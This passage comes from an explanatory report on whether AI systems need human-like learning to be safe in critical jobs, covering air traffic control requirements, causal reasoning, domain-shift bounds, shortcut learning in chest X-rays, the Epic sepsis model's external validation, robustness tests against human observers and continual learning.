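So an ordinary program can pass this test without learning anything. A human controller has an advantage when a directive takes a form nobody prepared for, such as an instruction to keep arrivals away from a construction crane until workers take it down. The program has no stored number to change, but the controller knows what a crane is and can work out which routes pass too close to it. This example is a better argument for human-like abilities than the separation distance. People also question orders that make no sense, whereas a program that immediately applies every new value will also apply a typing error, unless someone has added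 a check.

### The scores of 2018

Bieger and Thórisson then scored existing approaches against the list by examining their designs, without running them. This method works even for systems that haven't been built yet, but it can't show how well the parts would perform.

They judged that neural networks failed almost every requirement, despite excellent results in perception, language and games. In their view, a network couldn't pass on its subtasks one by one, needed many passes over large data sets, and forgot one task when it learned another. They rated decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests, as easy to understand but poor at reusing what they had learned. Inductive programming, which infers a program from examples, produced readable programs that could accept a varying number of aircraft, but a programmer still had to write a large part of each one.

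Only two designs, NARS and AERA, came out well. NARS reasons with a logic designed for incomplete knowledge. AERA, Thórisson's own system, builds many small models of how things affect each other and chains them together. According to Computer Weekly, AERA learned to play either role in a TV-style interview after observing people for 20 hours. Bieger and Thórisson report no trial of either system on arrival control. They estimated that a graduate student would need about a year to learn NARS well enough to build a suitable version.

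These scores are the opinion of two researchers in 2018, one of whom was judging his own work. They also predate language models that take new instructions in plain text, so the verdict on neural networks should be checked against new measurements before anyone applies it to current models.

The scores help to separate the capability reading from the mechanism reading, and they fit Bieger and Thórisson's remark that a machine need not copy human mechanisms. Neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, scored worst on their list of requirements, while a system built on formal logic scored very well. People would also fail some of the requirements, because no human controller can print out what she has learned as readable rules or submit her judgement to automatic verification.

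### Requirements from theories of thinking

In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) proposed ten "axioms of intelligence" for machines that could rival human cognition in general. They argued that such machines must combine causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development, and that even this might not be enough. According to Computer Weekly's summary, a machine should also keep track of the arguments for and against each hypothesis, and represent what it doesn't know when it makes a plan.

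*IWSSL*, Thórisson's (2022) introduction to the workshop papers, describes these as disprovable claims intended to motivate young researchers, so they are not axioms in the mathematical sense. *The "Explanation Hypothesis" in General Self-Supervised Learning* (Thórisson, 2022) also claims that such a machine must generate explanations internally as a basic principle of its operation. This claim is closer to the mechanism reading because it concerns how the machine works inside.

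Bieger and Thórisson's 19 requirements for arrival control don't mention causal relations, which Thórisson elsewhere treats as indispensable. They may have assumed that the requirement to deal with unforeseen situations covers them. Or the need for causal relations may be less obvious to a builder who starts from the job the system has to do.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) draws on research with infants, children and adults to identify several ingredients that make human learning powerful and that most AI systems of the time lacked.

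Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding of how objects behave. Infants about two months old already expect an object to persist, to move along a smooth path and not to pass through other objects. A driver uses the same understanding when she expects a cyclist who has gone behind a van to reappear on the other side.

Intuitive psychology is the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. Lake and colleagues describe one figure moving towards a box while another blocks its way. The second figure seems to be hindering the first, but if the box contains something harmful and the first figure doesn't know it, the second is helping. A system that relied on visible cues would need an exception for this case, and another for when the first figure knows about the danger and wants the box anyway. A system that inferred goals and beliefs could handle all three cases with the same reasoning.

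Compositionality means building new ideas from familiar parts. Someone who knows wheels, platforms and handlebars can make sense of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle after seeing it once. Two other ingredients are causal models and learning to learn, which is closely related to transfer.

Lake and colleagues illustrated the difference these capabilities make with Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of practice, a network called DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions later reached 96% of the professional's score, again after far more practice than a person needs. In an informal trial, two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within about 20 minutes.

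As with Cummings's tiger, the comparison ignores that people had earlier experience and DQN had none. Lake and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that the ability to use earlier experience is exactly what machines need.

Their other proposal, that a player needs a model of the game separate from its goals, matters more for safety. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately play for a different goal, such as the lowest possible score or as close to 300 points as possible without going over. DQN would have needed retraining. The new separation distance is a similar change, because the world works as before and only the aim or the limit is different. Lake and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a player could switch so easily without such a model. That is a conjecture, and a network trained with the goal as an input might handle a limited range of such changes.

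They don't claim that every AI system needs these ingredients. They call it perfectly reasonable to build AI without human inspiration, and take no position on whether a machine should learn the ingredients or have them built in. But they write that perfect autonomous driving requires intuitive psychology, since a car could predict a pedestrian's movements better by inferring whether he has noticed the car or is chasing a ball. They expect such reasoning to help most where training data is scarce, as in unusual construction zones. They present these remarks as speculation and don't test them.

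Both lists include learning from few examples, transfer and learning by watching an expert. Lake and colleagues don't include switching off a single function or checking it automatically, because a theory of the mind doesn't have to meet the practical requirements of a control room. Bieger and Thórisson say almost nothing about understanding pilots, although a controller who hears a hesitant reply may need to guess what the pilot has misunderstood.

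### Three levels of causal question

Causal reasoning has the most exact definition, largely thanks to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what we can learn about one thing from seeing another. Intervention questions concern what will happen if someone acts. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes the levels as seeing, doing and imagining.

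An airport might have records of 1,000 arrivals in which controllers told half of the aircraft to slow down early, and software raised an alert whenever two aircraft came too close.

| Traffic | Slowed | Alerts among these | Not slowed | Alerts among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Quiet | 100 | 1 (1%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 41 (8.2%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

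At the level of association, alerts are more common among the slowed aircraft. This association would help predict alerts, but a system that used it to choose actions would stop slowing aircraft, which would be a dangerous mistake. Controllers slow aircraft mostly when traffic is busy, and busy traffic causes more alerts. Within each kind of traffic, the slowed aircraft have half the alert rate of the others.

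To answer the intervention question, Pearl's method averages over the traffic conditions $z$ in the proportions in which they occur:

$$P(\text{alert} \mid do(\text{slow})) = \sum_z P(\text{alert} \mid \text{slow}, z)\,P(z) = 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 5.5\%$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the speed rather than just observing it. The same calculation for not slowing gives 11%, so slowing every aircraft would halve the alerts. But the formula is correct only if nothing besides traffic influences both the controller's choice and the risk of an alert. We can't confirm that from these records, so the assumption has to come from someone who knows how the control tower works. This is what Pearl means when he says that passive observation can't answer such questions, however much data there is. An experiment could answer them, but no airport would slow aircraft at random.

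Suppose an investigator asks whether slowing a particular aircraft would have prevented an alert. The aircraft arrived in busy traffic, was not slowed and set off the alert. Out of every 100 aircraft arriving in such traffic, 20 set off an alert if they are not slowed and 10 do if they are. Slowing might spare 10 of the 20 and change nothing else, or it might spare all 20 and cause alerts for 10 others. Both possibilities fit the figures, so the probability that slowing would have prevented this alert is between 50% and 100%. Even a perfect experiment would leave this range, because nobody can fly the same approach twice. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that, more generally, data at one level almost always leave questions at a higher level open. To narrow the range, the investigator needs a model of how speed, wind and spacing produced this particular alert.

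Pearl concludes that a machine can't be robust to changing conditions without a causal model of its environment. His argument shows what information is needed, but not that the machine has to work it out itself. Engineers could do the causal analysis in advance and give the machine a simple rule for slowing aircraft in busy traffic. The machine needs its own causal model only when conditions change in a way the engineers didn't analyse.

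### Capabilities, hazards and tests

In the table below, "task" marks a capability that Bieger and Thórisson required for arrival control, and "theory" marks one taken from an account of human thinking or causal reasoning. The tests are only outlines, and each still needs a pass mark.

| Capability | Hazard it guards against | Observable test | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to announced changes | The machine follows yesterday's rule while people follow today's | Announce a new minimum distance and check every later plan, with no retraining | Task |
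| Withstanding unannounced changes | Performance collapses before anyone notices the change | Alter the conditions without notice and measure how far and how suddenly performance falls | Task |
| Knowing its limits | The machine acts confidently on a case it can't handle | Mix in cases beyond its competence and count missed warnings and false alarms | Task |
| Continual learning | Knowledge goes out of date, or new learning erases old | Teach a new task in service, then repeat the tests for all the earlier ones | Task |
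| Separate control of functions | One faulty function forces staff to switch off everything | Switch off one function and check that the others still work | Task |
| Managing time and varying inputs | A correct answer comes too late, or extra aircraft overload the system | Add aircraft and an urgent request halfway through a task | Task |
| Understandable decisions | Nobody can find or correct the cause of an error | Plant a known fault and see whether staff can trace it | Task |
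| Learning from few examples | A new procedure comes into force before much data exists | Demonstrate the procedure once, then test it on variations | Both |
| Transfer, or learning to learn | Each new duty requires a long period of unreliable practice | Compare the examples needed with and without earlier training | Both |
| Learning by watching people | The machine copies an action where the reason for it doesn't apply | Demonstrate an action, then remove the reason for it | Both |
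| Intuitive physics | The machine ignores an object that it can no longer see | Hide a moving object and check where the machine expects it to reappear | Theory |
| Intuitive psychology | The machine misjudges what a person is about to do | Show the same movement with different goals and compare the predictions | Theory |
| Compositionality | Familiar things in an unfamiliar combination confuse the machine | Train on the parts separately and test on new combinations | Theory |
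| Causal models | The machine acts on a misleading correlation | Ask it to predict the effect of a rare action, then try that action in a simulator | Theory |

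## How far does what a system has learned carry over to new conditions and new tasks?

Several of the capabilities in that table depend on how well a system performs away from its training data. Withstanding unannounced changes means doing the same task under new conditions, such as reading X-rays from a hospital with different scanners, while transfer means doing a new task. Engineers usually know a model's error on held-out examples before they install it, but that figure is a surprisingly poor guide to how well the model will do either.

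Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of 10,000 held-out pictures, sampled at random from one hospital. Its accuracy on all such pictures from that hospital is very probably within half a percentage point of 95%. With 100,000 pictures, the margin would shrink to about a seventh of a point. Both margins apply only to that hospital.

### A bound on error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can conclude about error somewhere else. They consider a model that gives yes-or-no answers, trained in a source domain (the first hospital) and used in a target domain (the second). They prove that

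$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is the model, and $H$ is the class of models that training could have produced. The target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the model's error at the second hospital, and the held-out test measures the source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$.

The middle term is about how different the two hospitals' patients look to models of this class:

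$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) = 2\sup_{h,h' \in H}\Big|\Pr_{D_S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{D_T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

The divergence depends on how often two models from the class disagree at each hospital. It is twice the largest difference in that rate between the hospitals for any pair of models, so it runs from 0 to 2. Calculating it requires X-rays from both hospitals but no diagnoses.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error that any single model in the class can have across the two hospitals. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in the class does well at both, so training at the first hospital can't produce one that does.

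The proof compares $h$ with the best joint model, $h^*$, in three steps. At the second hospital, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement at the first hospital plus half the divergence. Their disagreement at the first hospital is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

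A developer would struggle to estimate the last two terms in advance. The divergence requires X-rays from the second hospital, which a developer who doesn't yet know the customer can't have. Even with X-rays from both, an estimate from a sample needs an allowance for chance:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

Here $m'$ is the number of X-rays from each hospital and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way. With $d = 1{,}000$, a million X-rays from each hospital and a 5% risk, the allowance is 0.68, or 68 percentage points of error. Large networks have VC dimensions far above 1,000. Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct diagnoses from the second hospital, and a developer who had plenty of those could test the model there instead. Ben-David and colleagues mostly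 assume that $\lambda$ is small.

Researchers have since proved many similar bounds. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), these also generally relate the two errors through some measure of divergence, so the difficulty isn't limited to one theorem.

### Two cues and two hospitals

An invented example shows how a model with an excellent test score can fail. The model looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and half of the patients have it. One cue is a metal marker, which technicians at the training hospital happen to place differently on the ward with the sickest patients. The marker gives the right answer for 95% of patients at that hospital, but for only 50% at a new hospital where technicians have other habits, which is no better than chance. The other cue is a cloudy patch in the lung, which gives the right answer for 85% of patients at both hospitals.

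If the model may use only one cue, training selects the marker, because its cross-entropy loss (the measure used in the road-sign example) is about 0.20, compared with 0.42 for the lung. The marker also scores 95% on held-out X-rays from the training hospital, so testing there supports the choice. At the new hospital, however, the model makes 500 mistakes per 1,000 patients, whereas it would have made 150 using the lung cue. At the training hospital, the lung cue would have led to 100 more mistakes per 1,000 than the marker. The marker is therefore the better choice if fewer than about 22% of future patients come from the new hospital, but the training procedure has no information about that share.

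A real model can use both cues, which lowers the loss further, to 0.14. If the cues err independently, the best model weights each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives the marker $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ and the lung $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.7$. The model therefore follows the marker whenever the two disagree, and the lung changes only the model's confidence.

| Cues | Model's confidence | Correct at training hospital | Correct at new hospital |
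|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Disagree | 77% | 77% | 15% |

Adding a sound cue hasn't improved the model's overall accuracy, which is still 95% at the training hospital and 50% at the new one. The model's confidence is also badly wrong at the new hospital, so staff there could easily trust it too much. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note that real image classifiers often give confident answers on unfamiliar kinds of input.

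The bound holds in this example, but the model with the lower bound has the higher true error. Suppose again that the model may use only one cue. The cues disagree on 18.5% of patients at the training hospital and 50% at the new one, so half the divergence is 0.315. The lung cue is the best joint model, with a total error of 0.30. The bound on error at the new hospital is then 0.665 for the marker and 0.765 for the lung, while the true errors are 0.50 and 0.15. Choosing the model with the lower bound would mean installing the marker. The last two terms of the bound are the same for every model in the class, so the choice depends only on the source error.

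Staff at the new hospital could notice that the cues disagree far more often than they should, even without knowing any patient's diagnosis. But the cues would also disagree 50% of the time if the marker had stayed reliable and the lung cue had become no better than chance. To find out which cue has failed, staff need to know some patients' diagnoses.

### Shortcuts in real X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found something similar in practice in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of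 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. When tested on Mount Sinai patients alone, its AUC was 0.805, and on NIH patients alone it was 0.733. The combined figure was higher largely because the network could tell the hospitals apart, and 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, had an AUC of 0.861.

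The team then tested this explanation by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varying how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the network's score rose on its own test and fell in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original gap, because Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia and its score of 0.815 is uncertain by about 0.07 either way.

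Another of their networks recognized which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. When a classifier can separate two hospitals this well, the divergence is close to its maximum, and the bound allows an error of nearly 100%. The actual decline was much smaller. When networks trained at one of the two hospitals were tested at the other, their scores fell from 0.750 to 0.695 and from 0.802 to 0.717. The bound is therefore a poor forecast of the decline, and nobody could have used it to rule out a larger one.

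*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that collecting data from hospitals in a single region did not solve the problem for COVID-19. Models trained on such data still did well on their own test set and badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are cases of shortcut learning. A network that recognizes cows on grass may miss one on a beach, because in training it could identify cows by the grass alone.

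They also describe shortcuts in animals and people, which complicates the claim that human-like learning would help, since people can also learn the wrong thing. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in color, until researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. Students who memorize a chapter may do better in a multiple-choice exam than those who try to understand it. Still, people do seem to depend less on context than networks do, since a missing background affects their recognition of objects much less.

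### A sepsis alarm in many hospitals

In medicine, the best-documented failure at new sites involves a simpler kind of model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within hours or days, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

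Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alarm for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

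Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what the model should predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition. In the bound, the difference between the two definitions increases $\lambda$, and no amount of training on Epic's definition would remove that part of the error.

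The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the orders predict the diagnosis well but come too late to serve as an early warning. The model was a regression formula with fixed weights, which shows that shortcuts also occur outside deep learning.

Other hospitals had similar trouble. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, and where a good alarm would have been most useful.

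Epic released a second version in 2022. The best comparable study of it, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems while the new version was in use. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and scored lower at every site, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

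These figures don't show that the new version carries over better, because each health system had first adjusted it on its own past patients. Epic had also changed the type of model and the data it learned from, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the local adjustment. Wong, Currey and colleagues say they can't comment on how the model would do without that adjustment.

Large differences remained after the adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, since the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up to 30% of cases at one site.

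For the cases it caught, the new version typically raised the alarm between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. That lead time is useful if staff can cope with the false alarms. None of these studies measured how much worse doctors perform when they move to an unfamiliar hospital. They show that the older model performed worse than advertised, but not whether a person's skill would have carried over better.

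### Distorted pictures, then and now

Vision researchers who compared people with neural networks around 2018 found that people were far better at recognizing objects in pictures with blur, noise and similar damage. Many networks relied more on texture than on shape, and could label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. In 2021, Houben and colleagues still described it as well known that networks do badly, compared with people, on data unlike their training data.

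ImageNet-C, the standard test at the time, added damage such as blur and compression to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. This damage was new to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Today's vision models are trained on enormous collections of pictures from the web, many of them blurred or badly compressed, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar images.

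In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds a picture from tiles that are themselves pictures, and another covers it with overlapping stars and circles. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a dark laboratory and chose one of 16 categories, such as bird, chair or boat. They earned a bonus for doing well.

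The best models matched or beat the best people on almost every kind of picture. They performed about equally on mosaics, bent vertical lines and a "glitch" effect, though the best person outperformed every model when the vertical lines were at their strongest. The best model did far better than the best person on pictures covered with shapes or stickers, and on pictures with a checkerboard of light and dark.

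The covered pictures are relevant to the half-hidden stop sign. People complete a partly hidden object without effort, and even infants can do it, so Li and colleagues included the shapes partly to test this ability. Cummings says bottom-up systems can't fill in what is missing well, but the best of the 58 models did it better than any of the 19 people. Many of the other models did much worse. Li and colleagues also found the pictures very difficult for GPT-4o, the model that struggled with half-hidden British signs. The test doesn't settle what would happen on a road, where a driver can take a second look and knows where to expect a sign.

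Luck probably inflates the best human score more than the best model score, because each person judged only about 600 pictures, while the full collection has more than 130,000. This is so even though the best model was picked from 58 and the best person from only 19, which gave the machines more chances. A more serious limitation is that the test uses only single, still pictures of common things, so it doesn't show whether a model can follow a half-hidden cyclist for several seconds.

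Li and colleagues also examined whether models and people fail on the same pictures. They used error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often that would happen by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The value of $\kappa$ is 1 if two observers err on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Between people and models it ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older and weaker models. The models had caught up with people in accuracy without their errors becoming more like people's. This is good evidence against the mechanism reading, at least for recognizing objects.

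A person and a machine can catch more of each other's errors if they make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 20% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4%. If their errors are correlated, with $\kappa$ near 0.4, both are wrong on about 10%. But different mistakes also make it hard for a supervisor to guess where the machine needs watching, which is a practical form of the FAA's worry about treating AI as a colleague.

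### From new conditions to new tasks

When the task itself changes, transfer is positive if earlier training helps and negative if it makes the system perform worse than it would have if trained from scratch. For example, a person who has crossed roads in Paris for years looks left first, which is dangerous in London because the nearest traffic comes from the right.

Two simple measures compare a system that has had earlier training with an identical one that hasn't:

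$$G(n) = A_{\text{pre}}(n) - A_{\text{fresh}}(n), \qquad R(a) = \frac{n_{\text{fresh}}(a)}{n_{\text{pre}}(a)}$$

$G(n)$ is the pretrained system's accuracy minus the fresh system's after both have seen $n$ examples of the new task. $R(a)$ is the number of examples the fresh system needs to reach accuracy $a$, divided by the number the pretrained system needs. If the fresh system needs 5,000 and the pretrained one 500, $R$ is 10. Negative transfer makes $G$ negative and $R$ less than 1.

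To measure the effect of transfer, the two systems being compared have to be identical in every other way. In the road-sign experiment, the pretrained VGG16 beat the team's own network by 3 points, but the two networks also had different designs, so some of that gain may not come from transfer.

Even so, pretraining can teach a network something general. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a review of research up to January 2023, say it is accepted that networks trained on simple tasks can learn generally useful representations, not only tricks for one task. Researchers still disagreed about how far good scores on curated datasets carry over to real use.

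Whether old data helps also depends on how much new data there is. Ben-David and colleagues studied a learner that minimizes a weighted mixture of its errors in the two domains, with weight $\alpha$ on the target:

$$\varepsilon_\alpha(h) = \alpha\,\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_S(h)$$

The weighted mixture of old-domain and target error can differ from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on target data. Giving more weight to target data therefore reduces the influence of any mismatch between the domains, but a handful of target examples gives a noisy estimate of target error. Relying on the old data helps when target examples are few, but may do more harm than good when there are many. In experiments on judging opinions in text, intermediate weights worked better than using only one source of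 data or counting every example equally. A hospital that adjusts a sepsis model on its own patients makes the same compromise.

In the pneumonia study, adding Mount Sinai's X-rays to the NIH's lowered the AUC on NIH patients from 0.750 to 0.733 but raised it in Indiana from 0.725 to 0.815. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, but they show why a single number for transfer can mislead, since the same extra data may help in one place and hurt in another.

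A robot trained to load a dishwasher might meet an unfamiliar cup, work in an unfamiliar kitchen, or have to unload the machine instead. These changes depart from its training by different amounts, and an average success rate over all three would hide which one caused the failures. Small losses in reliability also compound over a robot's task, which doesn't happen in picture labelling. Suppose that loading takes 50 movements and that one bad movement ruins the job. If each movement succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes 61% of its attempts, but at 97% it finishes only 22%. The same drop in a picture classifier's accuracy would be hardly noticeable. A robot that notices a dropped cup and picks it up again can avoid many of these failures, so the ability to recover may matter more than precision in each movement.

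### Does a childhood count as training data?

In comparisons such as the one for Frostbite, machines usually need far more practice than people. The standard objection to these comparisons is that people start with a childhood's experience of seeing and moving, and a brain shaped by evolution.

By a crude count, people and some vision models have seen similar numbers of images. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day spends about 420 million seconds looking at things by the age of 20. At around three glances a second, that is about 1.3 billion views. Several of the models in Li and colleagues' comparison learned from LAION-2B, a web collection of roughly two billion captioned pictures.

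But the totals count very different things. Most of a person's glances fall on the same few rooms and faces, whereas a web collection covers far more of the world and includes written descriptions. A child, however, can walk around a chair, push it over and ask what it is. It is therefore hard to tell from the totals whether a person or a system learns more from each picture.

Evolution seems to work more like a choice of design than a store of examples. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. That leaves room for useful tendencies, such as an infant's expectation that objects persist, but not for a library of pictures. Engineers can also build such tendencies into AI systems. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, and it learned where each shape usually appeared instead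 of what the shape looked like. They point out that a convolutional network, whose design treats all parts of a picture alike, could not have taken this shortcut.

The objection is right that people don't start from nothing, and it considerably weakens the Frostbite comparison. It matters less to someone deciding whether to install a system. By then the person's childhood and the system's pretraining are both over, and the buyer needs to know how much more experience each would need in the new conditions.

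Judged this way, the gap depends heavily on the skill. On the distorted pictures, the best model did about as well as the best person or better, although the people had two practice rounds and the models had no special training. Li and colleagues improved a strong model further by training it on 336,000 distorted pictures, though fewer might have sufficed. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on pictures covered with stickers. There are not even a thousand examples of an emergency that has happened only twice, so a person who can learn from one account of it has an advantage.

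### What more data can fix

Some gaps, such as the one for blur, have narrowed because training collections grew to include conditions that used to be unfamiliar. This is valuable even if it isn't deep generalization, since a car trained on every kind of snow has less need to reason about snow. The results on new distortions suggest a further benefit. Li and colleagues think the best models now draw on many cues, probably including the background, so they don't collapse when one cue fails. This would have helped the model in the two-hospital example if it had learned several other cues that together could outweigh the marker.

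Shortcuts are harder to remove. Geirhos and colleagues observe that they don't disappear when a data set grows by several orders of magnitude, because a larger collection usually contains the same regularities. With a hundred times as many X-rays from the training hospital, the marker would still indicate the right answer 95% of the time and the lung 85%. X-rays from places where technicians use the marker differently would change the outcome. More data also can't settle a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Someone has to choose a definition, then relabel the cases.

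Developers who want to know how a model will perform at new hospitals should therefore keep whole hospitals, rather than random patients, out of training, and base their reported uncertainty on the number of hospitals tested. If a model passes at 10 randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at as many as 26% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. It would have to pass at about 100 to lower that figure to 3%, however many patients each hospital has.

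## Can current systems keep learning in service, and do regulators allow it?

A doctor who moves to an unfamiliar hospital adjusts to its habits within weeks, but most AI models never adapt after they are installed. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use. When conditions change, engineers retrain the model elsewhere and then install the updated version.

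They argue that a bigger training set can't remove the problem, because new cases will always arise that it doesn't contain and because conditions change over time. Cummings objects to data collection on similar grounds. But this shows only that somebody has to keep updating the system, not that the machine has to do so by itself, which is the disputed point for critical systems.

"Essentially nothing" is also a slight exaggeration. Language models adapt to their current input. Adaptive controllers, which Dupoux and colleagues themselves list among the ways of learning from action, re-estimate a few quantities while a machine runs, such as the weight of its load. Engineers decide beforehand which quantities may change, which makes these controllers much easier to approve.

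### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts, loosely modelled on how children and animals learn.

System A learns from observation. Infants can tell monkey faces apart at six months, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces from what they see around them. The AI counterpart is a network that learns by predicting missing or future parts of its data. It works well with very large datasets, but it doesn't select its own data and has difficulty separating causes from coincidences through observation alone.

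System B learns from action, much as children learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling rather than by copying adults. The AI counterpart is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earned a reward. It can find solutions that nobody demonstrated, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts, so it can't practise with real passengers.

System A's predictions let System B reject bad actions without trying them, and System B can move a camera or push an object to get data that System A lacks.

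System M, the controller, uses signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to select which part should be active and whether it should learn. Suppose a hospital delivery robot meets a new type of door and its predictions fail. System M stops the usual routine and activates System A to observe how nurses open the door. When the corridor is empty, it activates System B to try the handle.

System M would not learn during the robot's life. The proposal is to set it by simulated evolution. An outer loop would create many robots with different starting settings, run each through a whole simulated life and keep the settings that worked best. Each life yields only one data point, so the search would need millions of simulated lives.

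No complete working version of Dupoux and colleagues' design exists. They report no experiments, call the design a "tentative blueprint" and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away". They can point to working parts, such as MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, but engineers still fix how and when MuZero learns. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes another part, a world model that LeCun helped to develop. This learned simulator predicts what will happen next and corrects itself during planning if, for instance, an object is lighter than expected.

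The proposal by Dupoux and colleagues fits the capability reading, because it draws ideas from biology but doesn't insist on replicating natural intelligence. They acknowledge a conflict between adaptability and controllability, and suggest that people may need to be able to audit and constrain System M. A fixed controller would be easier to inspect than a changing one, but an inspector who knew exactly when the robot would learn still wouldn't know what it would learn.

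### Why new learning overwrites old

The most familiar obstacle to learning in service is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys performance on an old one. This can happen even in a model with only two weights.

Suppose a truck's computer corrects the brake pressure using two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is 1 on a wet road, and the second, $x_2$, is 1 when the truck is loaded. The correction is

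$$c = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

In the first task, the truck is loaded, the road is wet, and the right correction is +2. Both weights start at zero. Both inputs are 1, so each weight affects the error equally, and training raises both to 1.

The second task is an empty truck on a wet road, for which the right correction is −1. The model gives +1, because only $w_1$ counts. The squared error is $(w_1 + 1)^2$, and its slopes are

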